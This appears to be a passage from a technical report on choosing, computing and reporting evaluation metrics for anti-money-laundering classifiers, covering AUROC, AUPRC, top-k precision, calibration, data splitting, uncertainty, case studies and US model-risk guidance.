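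They tested this with two simulated groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPRC helped the 5% group much more than the 1% group. In the more realistic version, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups about equally.

The effect was mild on four real datasets, split by sex and by race. It was larger where the groups' prevalences differed more, but no dataset had a gap as wide as the simulation's, and none concerned money laundering.

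A bank could easily have a wider gap. In EY's small survey, 14% of retail banking alerts led to a SAR, compared with 0.2% in markets businesses. If a bank used one model for both, tuning it by overall AUPRC would probably improve the retail ranking first. The bank might not notice a decline in markets, because so few positives come from there. Calculating AUPRC separately for each business would reveal the decline.

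### Which part of the ranking a bank uses

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody knows how the model will be used, when misses are especially harmful, or when several groups should benefit equally. They reason that when misses are especially harmful, the user will set a low threshold, so mistakes near the top of the list won't change who gets missed. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much more harmful than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern.

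That reasoning works less well when positives are as rare as in the running example. In the earlier sampling example, the 10,000 transactions just below A's threshold contained 100 positives, and the remaining 982,000 contained another 100. A bank that considered a miss as bad as 500 false alerts would review the 10,000, where one in 100 is positive, but not the rest, where one in 9,820 is. It would flag 18,000 transactions in total, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Even this bank would have no use for the other 98% of the ROC curve's horizontal range.

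Rarity therefore does matter, because it pushes the useful thresholds towards the top of the list unless misses are extraordinarily costly. But AUPRC can put too much weight on the top of the list. In the running example it depends mostly on the first 1,000 transactions, while the bank just described would care a great deal about the next 17,000.

The Tartu thesis shows how much the choice of ranking measure depends on costs. Hiiu and Karumaa roughly estimated that a missed mule costs about 1,300 times as much as a false alert. At that ratio, their published results for the retrained, oversampled XGBoost model imply that the cheapest threshold flags about 12–16% of legitimate customers. Mistakes well down the list would then matter, which is an argument for AUROC. But Hiiu and Karumaa also say that flagging 7% would create an impractical number of investigations, which is an argument for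 measures that focus on the top of the list.

AUROC and AUPRC can disagree about which of two models is better only if the models' curves cross. They disagreed on AMLNet, one of the simulated datasets that Lim and colleagues used. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.950 and an average precision of 0.373, while a graph-based model called GAGA had 0.878 and 0.478. GAGA was probably better near the top of the ranking and worse further down. A bank could check this by plotting both curves and comparing them at the number of alerts it can review.

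Beam simulated pairs of similar models to see which measure better distinguished them despite random variation between test samples. AUROC was generally better, but AUPRC was better for strong models and rare positives, as in many AML comparisons. The simulation assumed that a better model raises the scores of all positives by the same amount, but real improvements may help detect only one type of laundering.

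Two more recent papers are relevant to the dispute, though neither replies directly to McDermott and colleagues. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compares methods for predicting missing connections in networks. On imbalanced test data, AUROC and AUPRC often ranked the methods differently, and the paper recommends AUPRC as the first choice. The disagreement is evidence that the choice of measure matters, but it can't show which ranking was right.

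*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC for users who must limit the share of alerts that are false. It rejects AUROC for the usual reason. It rejects AUPRC because that measure is based on the highest precision possible at each level of recall, whereas these users need the highest recall possible at a minimum level of precision. The paper proposes an area based on recall at each minimum precision instead. A bank with a fixed number of analysts has a different constraint, since it must limit the total number of alerts.

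### Precision and recall among the top k cases

If a bank can review k cases, it can measure performance on the k highest-scored ones directly:

precision at k = positives in the top k / k

recall at k = positives in the top k / all positives

In the running example, setting B corresponds to k = 1,000 and setting A to k = 8,000. For a given k and dataset, both measures rank models in the same order, but a bank can calculate only precision at k from reviewed cases alone.

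Lim and colleagues report recall at three alert budgets. The interbank test data contained 2,723 positives, and this count lets us calculate precision and the highest possible recall at each budget. The comparison column shows the best result at each budget among the other models trained on account-level labels.

| Alerts reviewed | Highest possible recall | TRACK: recall | TRACK: precision | Best other model: recall | Best other model: precision |
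|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.5% | 95% | 3.5% | 95% |
| 500 | 18.4% | 15.0% | 82% | 16.1% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 36.7% | 27.1% | 74% | 27.6% | 75% |

With 100 alerts, a recall of 3.5% is close to the maximum, even though it looks low. Recall at k should therefore appear with its maximum, k divided by the number of positives, just as AUPRC should appear with prevalence.

The table also shows that average precision can favour the wrong model for a given team. Lim and colleagues chose it as their main measure because investigators have limited time, and TRACK had the highest average precision on this network. But a team that could review 500 accounts would have found about 30 more positives with another model. The gap at 1,000 alerts is small enough to be due to chance. On three of the other four datasets, TRACK's lead at 500 and 1,000 alerts was larger, so these results don't justify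 dismissing it.

The right k depends on how often the bank produces a list, because the top 1,000 cases from one day's transactions are a very different group from the top 1,000 in six months. Deprez and colleagues used k = 10 for their simulated networks and k = 1,000 for two larger public datasets. These values make sense for a benchmark but aren't tailored to any particular team.

Tied scores can also make precision at 10 ambiguous. Deprez and colleagues left it out for two older methods because so many accounts had the same score that the "top ten" contained more than ten accounts.

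Conversely, a bank can ask what share of transactions it must review to reach a target recall. In the running example, 80% recall requires reviewing 0.8% of transactions, while a random ranking would require 80%.

### The DNB study

In 2020, Jullum and colleagues published an early test of these measures on real bank data. They trained XGBoost models on DNB's transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested them on the second half of 2016. The test set contained 147 reported transactions and 4,820 others, half of them unreported alerts and half ordinary transactions.

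The researchers tested which negatives a model needs to learn from by training one version on all types of transaction, one without the unreported alerts, and one without the ordinary transactions.

| Training data | AUROC, all cases | AUROC, alerts only | Review for 95% recall | Review for 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.907 | 0.822 | 31.5% | 20.3% |
| No unreported alerts | 0.852 | 0.706 | 37.3% | 26.0% |
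| No ordinary transactions | 0.872 | 0.819 | 45.2% | 26.8% |

Training the model without unreported alerts made it much worse at distinguishing reported alerts from harmless ones. Leaving out ordinary transactions barely affected the ranking of alerts, but the model misclassified more ordinary transactions as reported ones. A bank that wants only a triage model could apparently leave ordinary transactions out of its training data.

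DNB's existing system had no scores, so the researchers could not calculate an AUROC for it and instead compared how much of the test set staff would have to review. Staff had checked all 2,557 of the system's alerts, or 51.5% of the test set, and found all 147 reported transactions. Checking a random 95% of those alerts would find 95% of the reported transactions on average, and would mean reviewing 48.9% of the test set. With the model, staff could reach 95% recall by reviewing 31.5% of the test set, a reduction of 36%. For 80% recall, they would review 20.3% instead of 41.2%, a reduction of 51%.

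These percentages depend on the test set, in which Jullum and colleagues included as many ordinary transactions as unreported alerts. A real bank has vastly more ordinary transactions. The researchers expected slightly better results in production, since ordinary transactions are easier to dismiss. That expectation is reasonable for AUROC and for the share of cases to review, but it doesn't mean the model would still save work compared with the old system.

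Because the two kinds of negative are equally numerous, the AUROC of 0.907 is the simple average of the values for alerts and ordinary transactions. The value for alerts is 0.822, so the value for ordinary transactions must be about 0.992. This means that, on average, 0.8% of ordinary transactions score higher than a reported one. If DNB had 10 million ordinary transactions in the period, that would be 80,000 transactions, none of which, by definition, had raised an alert in the old system. A few very low-scoring reported transactions could account for much of that average, so the model might do far better at some thresholds, but the published figures don't show whether it does.

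The saving is much more certain if the bank keeps its rules and uses the model to triage the alerts. All 147 reported transactions came from alerts, so removing the ordinary transactions from the model's list would reduce the work without losing any reports. To keep 95% of the reported transactions, missing about seven, staff would review at most about 1,565 of the 2,557 alerts. With so few misses, the saving depends heavily on a handful of low-scoring transactions, and the researchers advise using this measure with care.

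Another limitation is that the old system had flagged every transaction labelled positive, so the model's recall covers only laundering that system caught. If the model gave a high score to laundering that no rule had caught, the test counted it as a false alert.

### Calibration and the Brier score

AUROC, AUPRC and the top-k measures depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave them unchanged. But a bank that sets its threshold from a cost ratio needs calibrated scores, which it can read as probabilities.

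The Tartu thesis shows how much ranking and calibration can differ. Only 1.9% of the customers the oversampled XGBoost model scored at 0.5 or more were known mules. With a calibrated model, at least half would have been. Oversampling had made mules look far more common than they were. Hiiu and Karumaa call another of their models "well-calibrated" because its scores cluster near 0 and 1, but only about 1.3% of the customers it scored at 0.5 or more were known mules. Scores near 0 and 1 indicate confident predictions, but calibration requires the scores to match the actual proportion of mules.

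The simplest check is to group cases by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that are positive. The Brier score instead puts the whole result in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative:

Brier score = average of (prediction − outcome)²

A prediction of 0.3 adds 0.49 if the case is positive and 0.09 if it is negative. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The score gets worse if the probabilities are miscalibrated or the model fails to separate positives from negatives.

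The DNB model trained on all types of transaction had a Brier score of 0.025, which looks excellent. But a system that gave every transaction the same probability, equal to the prevalence, would score

prevalence × (1 − prevalence)

In the DNB test set, prevalence was 147 / 4,967, or about 3%, so this constant prediction would score 0.029. The model's Brier score was only about 13% lower. On alerts alone, the model scored 0.047 against 0.054 for a constant prediction, again about 13% lower. At the running example's prevalence, a constant prediction would score 0.001, so a Brier score, like accuracy, means little without its baseline.

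The version trained without unreported alerts had a respectable AUROC of 0.852, but its Brier score was 0.340, roughly 12 times as bad as the constant prediction. On alerts alone, its Brier score was 0.655, about what a model would get by giving every harmless alert an 80% chance of being reported. Analysts could still have used its ranking to decide which cases to review first, but if the bank had treated the scores as probabilities when setting a threshold, it would have flagged nearly every alert.

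Even a good Brier score doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities near the threshold. Suppose each of setting A's 8,000 alerts in the running example had a true probability of 10%, but a model gave each one 5%. This error would add only 0.00002 to a Brier score of about 0.001, but a bank using a threshold of 6% would flag none of these alerts and miss the 800 real cases they contain.

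## Choosing and reporting metrics for a particular use

The right metric depends on what the bank will do with the model's scores. A classifier can raise alerts, close alerts from rules, rank an investigators' queue, or replace an existing control. For each use, the bank needs one metric to improve and a limit on something else, because it can get a good value on almost any single metric by neglecting the rest.

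| Use | Decision | Main metric | Limit | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising alerts | Which transactions to investigate | Real cases found | Number of alerts | Laundering that nobody has discovered |
| Closing rule alerts | Which alerts to close without review | Share of false alerts closed | Minimum share of real alerts kept | Cases that the rules missed |
| Ordering a queue | Which alerts to review first | Precision among the top k | Longest wait for any alert | One easily recognised crime filling the top |
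| Replacing a control | Whether to switch | Real cases found for the same number of reviews | Minimum recall for each risk type | Past reports, which favour the old control |

A bank can't directly measure the recall of a model that raises alerts, but it can choose between two such models by having each raise the same number of alerts on the same transactions and counting the real cases each finds.

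The Dutch Banking Association says a bank must decide how much suspicious behaviour it is prepared to miss before it lets a triage model close alerts, and mentions 95% recall as a possible target where there are enough good labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 rule alerts with 300 real cases among them, meeting that target means keeping at least 285 of the real cases. But if a model keeps exactly 285 in a test, its true recall could be from about 92% to 97%. The bank should therefore state whether the target applies to the estimate or to the lower end of that range.

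Ranking a queue doesn't close any alerts, so if analysts eventually review all of them, the order affects how soon they find the real cases but not recall. Suppose a team reviews setting B's 1,000 alerts at 100 a week. In random order, it finds about 50 real cases in the first week. In the model's order, it finds 90 if 90% of the top 100 alerts are real. Either way, it has found all 500 by the end of week ten. The right k is the number of alerts the team can review before delay starts to matter, and a limit on waiting time keeps low-ranked alerts from sitting unread indefinitely.

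Replacing a control is the hardest of the four to judge, because the bank's past reports came largely from the control it wants to replace. The association sorts its suggested methods by purpose and stage:

| Purpose | During development | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a new risk | Review samples above and below the threshold | Extrapolate from reviewed alerts, possibly with samples from below the threshold; review samples below the threshold |
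| Improve or replace a control | Measure partial recall on past SARs; review samples above and below the threshold | Compare the number of SARs with the old control's |

Partial recall appears only in the second row because a new risk has no past SARs to test against. The last cell is the weakest because defensive filing can inflate the number of SARs, and after the switch the bank no longer learns what the old rules would have caught. The association describes its list as non-exhaustive and recommends sampling below the threshold for production models in general, so a bank that replaces a control should do that too. It could also leave the old rules running in the background and review a sample of the alerts that only they would have raised, which takes much less work than a full parallel run.

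### Capacity limits

Suppose again that the bank's analysts can review only 1,000 alerts in the period that the running example covers. Setting A raises 8,000, so the bank can't use it, however much worse a missed case is than a false alert. If one missed case were as bad as 500 false alerts, A's net benefit would be 786 real cases and B's would be 499, but A's figure assumes a team large enough to review all 8,000 alerts. With the existing team, the backlog would grow by 7,000 alerts every period.

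The limit should be a number of alerts, or better, a number of hours. A minimum precision doesn't protect the team, because if the bank's transactions double and precision stays the same, the alerts double as well. A limit on alerts per 10,000 transactions has the same weakness. (A raises 80 per 10,000 and B raises 10.)

To turn alerts into staff, a bank can use:

analysts needed = daily alerts × hours per alert / productive hours per analyst per day

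The number of analysts needed depends heavily on the review time. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* applies its best single model's alert rate, 0.51 per 10,000, to a hypothetical 5 million transactions a day, which gives 255 alerts. At 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per analyst, the bank needs about 14 analysts. Elsewhere the paper assumes an hour per alert, which would raise the number to about 43.

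### Splitting data by time and by customer

Developers usually fit the model on a training set, choose its settings and threshold on a validation set, and measure the final result on a test set. If they divide the transactions among these sets at random, the test will probably be too easy.

A random split lets the model train on payments made after the ones it is tested on. It might train on a laundering scheme's payments from June and then be tested on the same scheme's payments from May. In production, it would have to flag the May payments without any data from June. Splitting by time, with the oldest data for training and the newest for testing, prevents this. Inputs such as a customer's average payment should likewise include only payments made before the one being scored.

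Late labels complicate a time split. If the test period ends last week, many investigations will still be open, and the bank will wrongly count some real cases as negatives. The test period should end early enough for most investigations to have finished, and training should use only labels the bank already had on the simulated training date.

The other reason is that a random split can put the same customer on both sides. A launderer with 50 payments might have 40 in the training set and 10 in the test set. The model could then catch those 10 by recognising that customer's habits, and the result would be weak evidence that it can catch anyone else. The Dutch Banking Association therefore says that all of a client's transactions must go into the same subset.

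That rule conflicts somewhat with the association's other requirement, that each subset should resemble the population the model will be used on in production. Most of a bank's customers next month will be existing customers, and a model that recognises a known suspect is useful. Splitting by both customer and time also shrinks the test set. If a bank trains on 70% of its customers in the first 70% of the period and tests on the other customers in the rest, the test set holds only 9% of the data instead of 30%. With 1,000 positives spread evenly, the test set would contain about 90.

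A reasonable compromise is to split the data by time and report recall separately for customers who were in the training data and customers who weren't. If recall is much lower for the second group, the bank knows that the model relies heavily on having seen the same customers in training.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

Developers should choose the threshold on the validation data, as they would any other setting, and then keep it fixed. If they choose it on the test set, they will tend to pick one that happens to suit that sample.

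Suppose developers with a 90% precision target lower the threshold on the test set until precision drops to that level. The report will show 90% for any model that can reach it, so the figure is no evidence that precision will be 90% next month. If they had fixed the threshold beforehand, precision on the test set could have come out at 80%, which would have warned them that the model might miss the target in use.

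Choosing the best of several models on the test set has the same effect. Suppose ten models each have a true recall of 80%, and the test set contains 40 positives. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the ten will have a measured recall of about 89% on average. Real models trained on the same data tend to miss the same cases, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

The association recommends keeping the test set unseen until the end and says test performance should not differ substantially from validation performance. Whether a difference is substantial depends on how much both figures could vary by chance.

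### How uncertain a recall figure is

With n positives in the test set, the 95% interval for recall is approximately

recall ± 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / n)

If recall is 80% on 1,000 positives, its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 0.0126, so recall is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way. With 40 positives, the standard error is 0.063 and the uncertainty is about 12 points either way. The approximation is rough for so few positives, and an exact calculation for 32 out of 40 gives a range of 64% to 91%.

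A bank needs four times as many positives to halve the interval. Extra negatives don't narrow it, so a test set of 10 million transactions can still give a very imprecise recall figure if few of them are positives. The same formula works for precision, with the number of alerts in place of n. Setting A's precision of 10% is calculated from 8,000 alerts, so its interval is 9.3% to 10.7%.

The formula assumes that the positives are independent, which is often wrong in AML. Suppose the 1,000 positives came from 100 customers with ten transactions each, and the model caught either all or none of each customer's transactions. The test would then contain only 100 independent results, and the uncertainty would be about 8 points instead of 2.5.

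F1 and AUPRC have no such simple formula. The Dutch Banking Association suggests bootstrapping, which means applying the finished model to many subsamples of the data and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the results. Where customers have several transactions each, the bank should resample whole customers. These intervals don't account for wrong or missing labels, so even a narrow one can still miss the true value.

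### Two studies with different thresholds

Two 2026 papers on simulated data show how these choices affect published results. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* sets its threshold on validation data. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, which tests graph neural networks (models that score a payment partly from the payments around it), reports the highest F1 along the precision–recall curve. Both papers split their data by time but don't keep customers separate between the splits. The table shows the best single model from the Rwandan study and the best model from the graph-based study.

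| | Rwandan study | Graph-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Positives in the test set | 1,697 | 2,094 |
| Prevalence in the test set | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| Threshold | Lowest with 90% precision on validation data | The one with the highest F1 |
| Account features | Earlier payments only | Payments from the whole period |
| Test precision | 88.9% | 63.8% |
| Test recall | 3.8% | 69.9% |
| AUPRC | 0.047 | 0.649 |
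| Confusion matrix | Published | Not published |

The two papers used different simulators, and laundering may be easier to find in one than in the other, which could explain why the second model looks far better. It is more useful to ask how far each paper's figures can be trusted on its own data than to compare the two models.

The Rwandan threshold procedure is sound. The researchers aimed for 90% precision on the validation data, and on the test data 64 of 72 alerts were real, or 88.9%. A small shortfall like this can happen when a threshold is tested on data that wasn't used to choose it. With so few alerts, the true precision could be anywhere from about 80% to 95%.

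Because the paper gives raw counts, readers can also check its claims. It says the model "reliably" captures laundering above 50,000 currency units, but the model missed 51 laundering transactions of that size and caught only 64 of any size. Even if all 64 were large, recall for large transactions would be 56%, and it is probably lower. The mistake was to look at the number of misses in each size band without dividing by the number of laundering transactions in that band.

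The comparison with a simple rule-based system is misleading too. The rules found 525 laundering transactions with 152,464 alerts, and the model found 64 with 72 alerts. The paper stresses that the model cuts the workload by roughly three orders of magnitude, but the model also finds 88% fewer cases. A fairer test, which allows the model more alerts, makes a much stronger argument for it. When analysts review the top 5% of the model's ranking, about 71,000 transactions, they find about 580 laundering cases, more than the rules find, with less than half as many alerts to review.

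The 90% precision target itself is harder to defend. The paper calls investigators' capacity the binding constraint, yet the 72 alerts in the test period would take only 24 hours to review at 20 minutes each. Reviewing the top 1% of the ranking would find about 172 more cases, with about 81 false alerts for each one. Some banks would want those cases and some wouldn't, but setting the target this high excludes them without anyone having considered the choice.

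In the graph-based study, it isn't clear how the best model's threshold was chosen. The paper describes trying all thresholds to find the highest F1, and recomputing the metrics on the test set. For the simplest model, the best threshold differs slightly between the training, validation and test data, as it would if the researchers had searched each set separately. For the best model, the threshold is 0.8567 on all three, which suggests a fixed threshold or a reporting error.

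The paper reports an F1 of 68.42%, but its precision of 63.77% and recall of 69.94% give 66.7%. The recall also can't be exactly right, since catching 1,464 of the 2,094 positives gives 69.91% and catching 1,465 gives 69.96%. The simplest model's figures pass both checks. The discrepancies are small, and a confusion matrix would have resolved them.

Choosing the threshold on the test set would probably have raised F1 only a little, given over 2,000 positives. Two other aspects of the study matter more. The researchers calculated each account's features, such as its number of payments and their average size, over the whole dataset, so the model trained on information from the test period. When scoring a test payment, the best model could also use payments made days later. That would be acceptable for a month-end review, but a bank that monitors daily would not have this information. The tree-based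 models shared the account features but could not use the surrounding payments, so some of the graph model's lead over them may come from its access to later payments.

The share of illicit payments also changed, from 0.10% in the validation set to 0.17% in the test set. At the validation share, with the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would fall from the test figure of 64% to about 51%, and F1 from 0.68 to about 0.59. A bank that used 0.68 as a forecast would be assuming that about 0.17% of its future payments will be illicit.

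The paper also uses conformal prediction to try to separate payments that need human review from those that don't. This method gives each payment one or more possible labels, so that the true label is included at a chosen rate, here 90% for each class. The best model gave 14.56% of test payments the single label "illicit", which the paper calls a "confident" decision. That is about 180,000 payments, of which at most 2,094 were illicit, so at least 98.8% of these labels were wrong. A 90% guarantee for each class still allows errors on about a tenth of innocent payments, which is too many for any team to review when nearly all payments are innocent.

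### What US supervisors ask for

US supervisors' current guidance on models does not specify which metric a bank should use. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance that had been in force since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that introduced the new text, also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used for AML.

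The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes testing in general terms. Testing may include out-of-sample testing (on cases the developers didn't use for training), out-of-time testing (on a different period), comparisons of alternative methods, and checks on the quality and relevance of the data. More important or complex models warrant more rigorous tests. Validation then covers whether the model's design makes sense, how its outputs compare with real-world outcomes, and whether it keeps working as customers and markets change.

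The guidance names no classification metric. It mentions a bank's "established performance thresholds", which leaves the bank to choose both the metric and the acceptable level. A bank could report only accuracy without contradicting any sentence in it, although under the guidance the comparison with outcomes should reflect the model's objectives and business use. The guidance also doesn't address the unknown outcomes of cases the bank didn't flag.

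The guidance is also not enforceable. It states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, but the agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, adds that the guidance should matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

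The guidance's definition of a model excludes deterministic rules. A bank that replaces a rule such as "flag cash deposits above $10,000" with a classifier therefore brings that control under the guidance, even if the classifier performs much better. This might discourage some banks from switching, but a bank that has never tested its rules has no basis for claiming that they are safer.

According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new guidance drops the old version's detailed discussion of several kinds of test, including benchmarking, early-warning metrics and the analysis of overrides, where staff overrule a model. The agencies did not replace the 2021 AML statement, which had covered duplicate testing and rapid updates to monitoring systems. Banks can still run all these tests, but they have fewer instructions, so reporting clearly what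 they did becomes more important.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which would include language models that investigate alerts or draft reports. In April, the agencies said they planned to seek public comment on banks' use of such systems. In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate them. The agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. According to the framework, the April principles still apply to other models (OCC, 2026), so an ordinary AML classifier remains under the April guidance. The framework includes components on testing and performance monitoring, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks.

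### What a report should contain

Since no supervisor's template settles the matter, a bank or researcher should publish enough for a reader to recalculate the results and apply different priorities:

- **The raw confusion-matrix counts.** From these, readers can work out every threshold-based metric in this report and spot arithmetic errors.
- **The definition of a positive, and the unit scored.** A SAR on a customer and a suspicious transaction are different things to count.
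- **Prevalence in the test data and in production.** Without both, nobody can convert precision from one to the other.
- **The threshold, and how and when the developers set it.** This includes which data they used and what they were trying to achieve.
- **Precision and recall, with intervals.** If the bank estimated recall from a sample, the interval should reflect the size of that sample.
- **Results by risk type and over time.** Each needs the number of positives as well as the number of misses.
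- **A comparison with the current system.** It should use the same cases and, if possible, the same number of alerts.

The table below is a completed report for setting A. It combines the running example with the earlier case in which a new model caught 800 positives and the old rules caught 400. The split by risk type also comes from an earlier example, and the other details are invented. The team is large enough to review 8,000 alerts a year, because the rules already produce that many.

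| Item | Setting A |
|---|---|
| Use | Raising alerts, in place of the bank's rules |
| Unit scored | One transaction |
| Positive label | A full and competent investigation would lead the bank to report the transaction |
| Data | Training on 2023, validation on 2024, test on all 1,000,000 transactions in 2025 |
| Confusion matrix | 800 TP, 7,200 FP, 200 FN, 991,800 TN |
| Prevalence | 0.1% in the test; 0.1% expected in production. At 0.05%, precision would be about 5% |
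| Threshold | Calibrated score of 2%, from a cost ratio of 50; fixed on the 2024 data before the test |
| Precision | 10% (95% interval 9.3–10.7%) |
| Recall | 80% (77–82%) |
| Workload | 80 alerts per 10,000 transactions; about 8,000 hours a year at one hour each |
| Recall by risk type | Structured cash deposits: 540 of 600, or 90% (87–92%). Money-mule transfers: 250 of 300, or 83% (79–87%). Shell-company payments: 10 of 100, or 10% (5–18%) |
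| Recall over time | January–April: 290 of 340, or 85%. May–August: 265 of 330, or 80%. September–December: 245 of 330, or 74% |
| Recall by customer | In the training data: 615 of 750, or 82%. New: 185 of 250, or 74% |
| Current rules, same data | 8,000 alerts, 400 of them real: precision 5%, recall 40% |
| Overlap with the rules | Keeps 300 of the rules' 400 real cases and adds 500 others |

A real bank would have to estimate the false negatives and true negatives and explain its method. Using the earlier random sample of 5,000, which contained one positive, it would report recall as "about 80%, but possibly as low as 46%", and the rows that break recall down would be even less precise.

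On these figures the bank has a strong case for switching, because the model finds twice as many real cases as the rules for the same number of alerts. It should keep any rules that catch shell-company payments, since the model misses nine in ten of those payments. It should also find out why recall fell by 11 points during the year, a drop that chance is unlikely to explain, and consider retraining the model on newer data before the model goes live.
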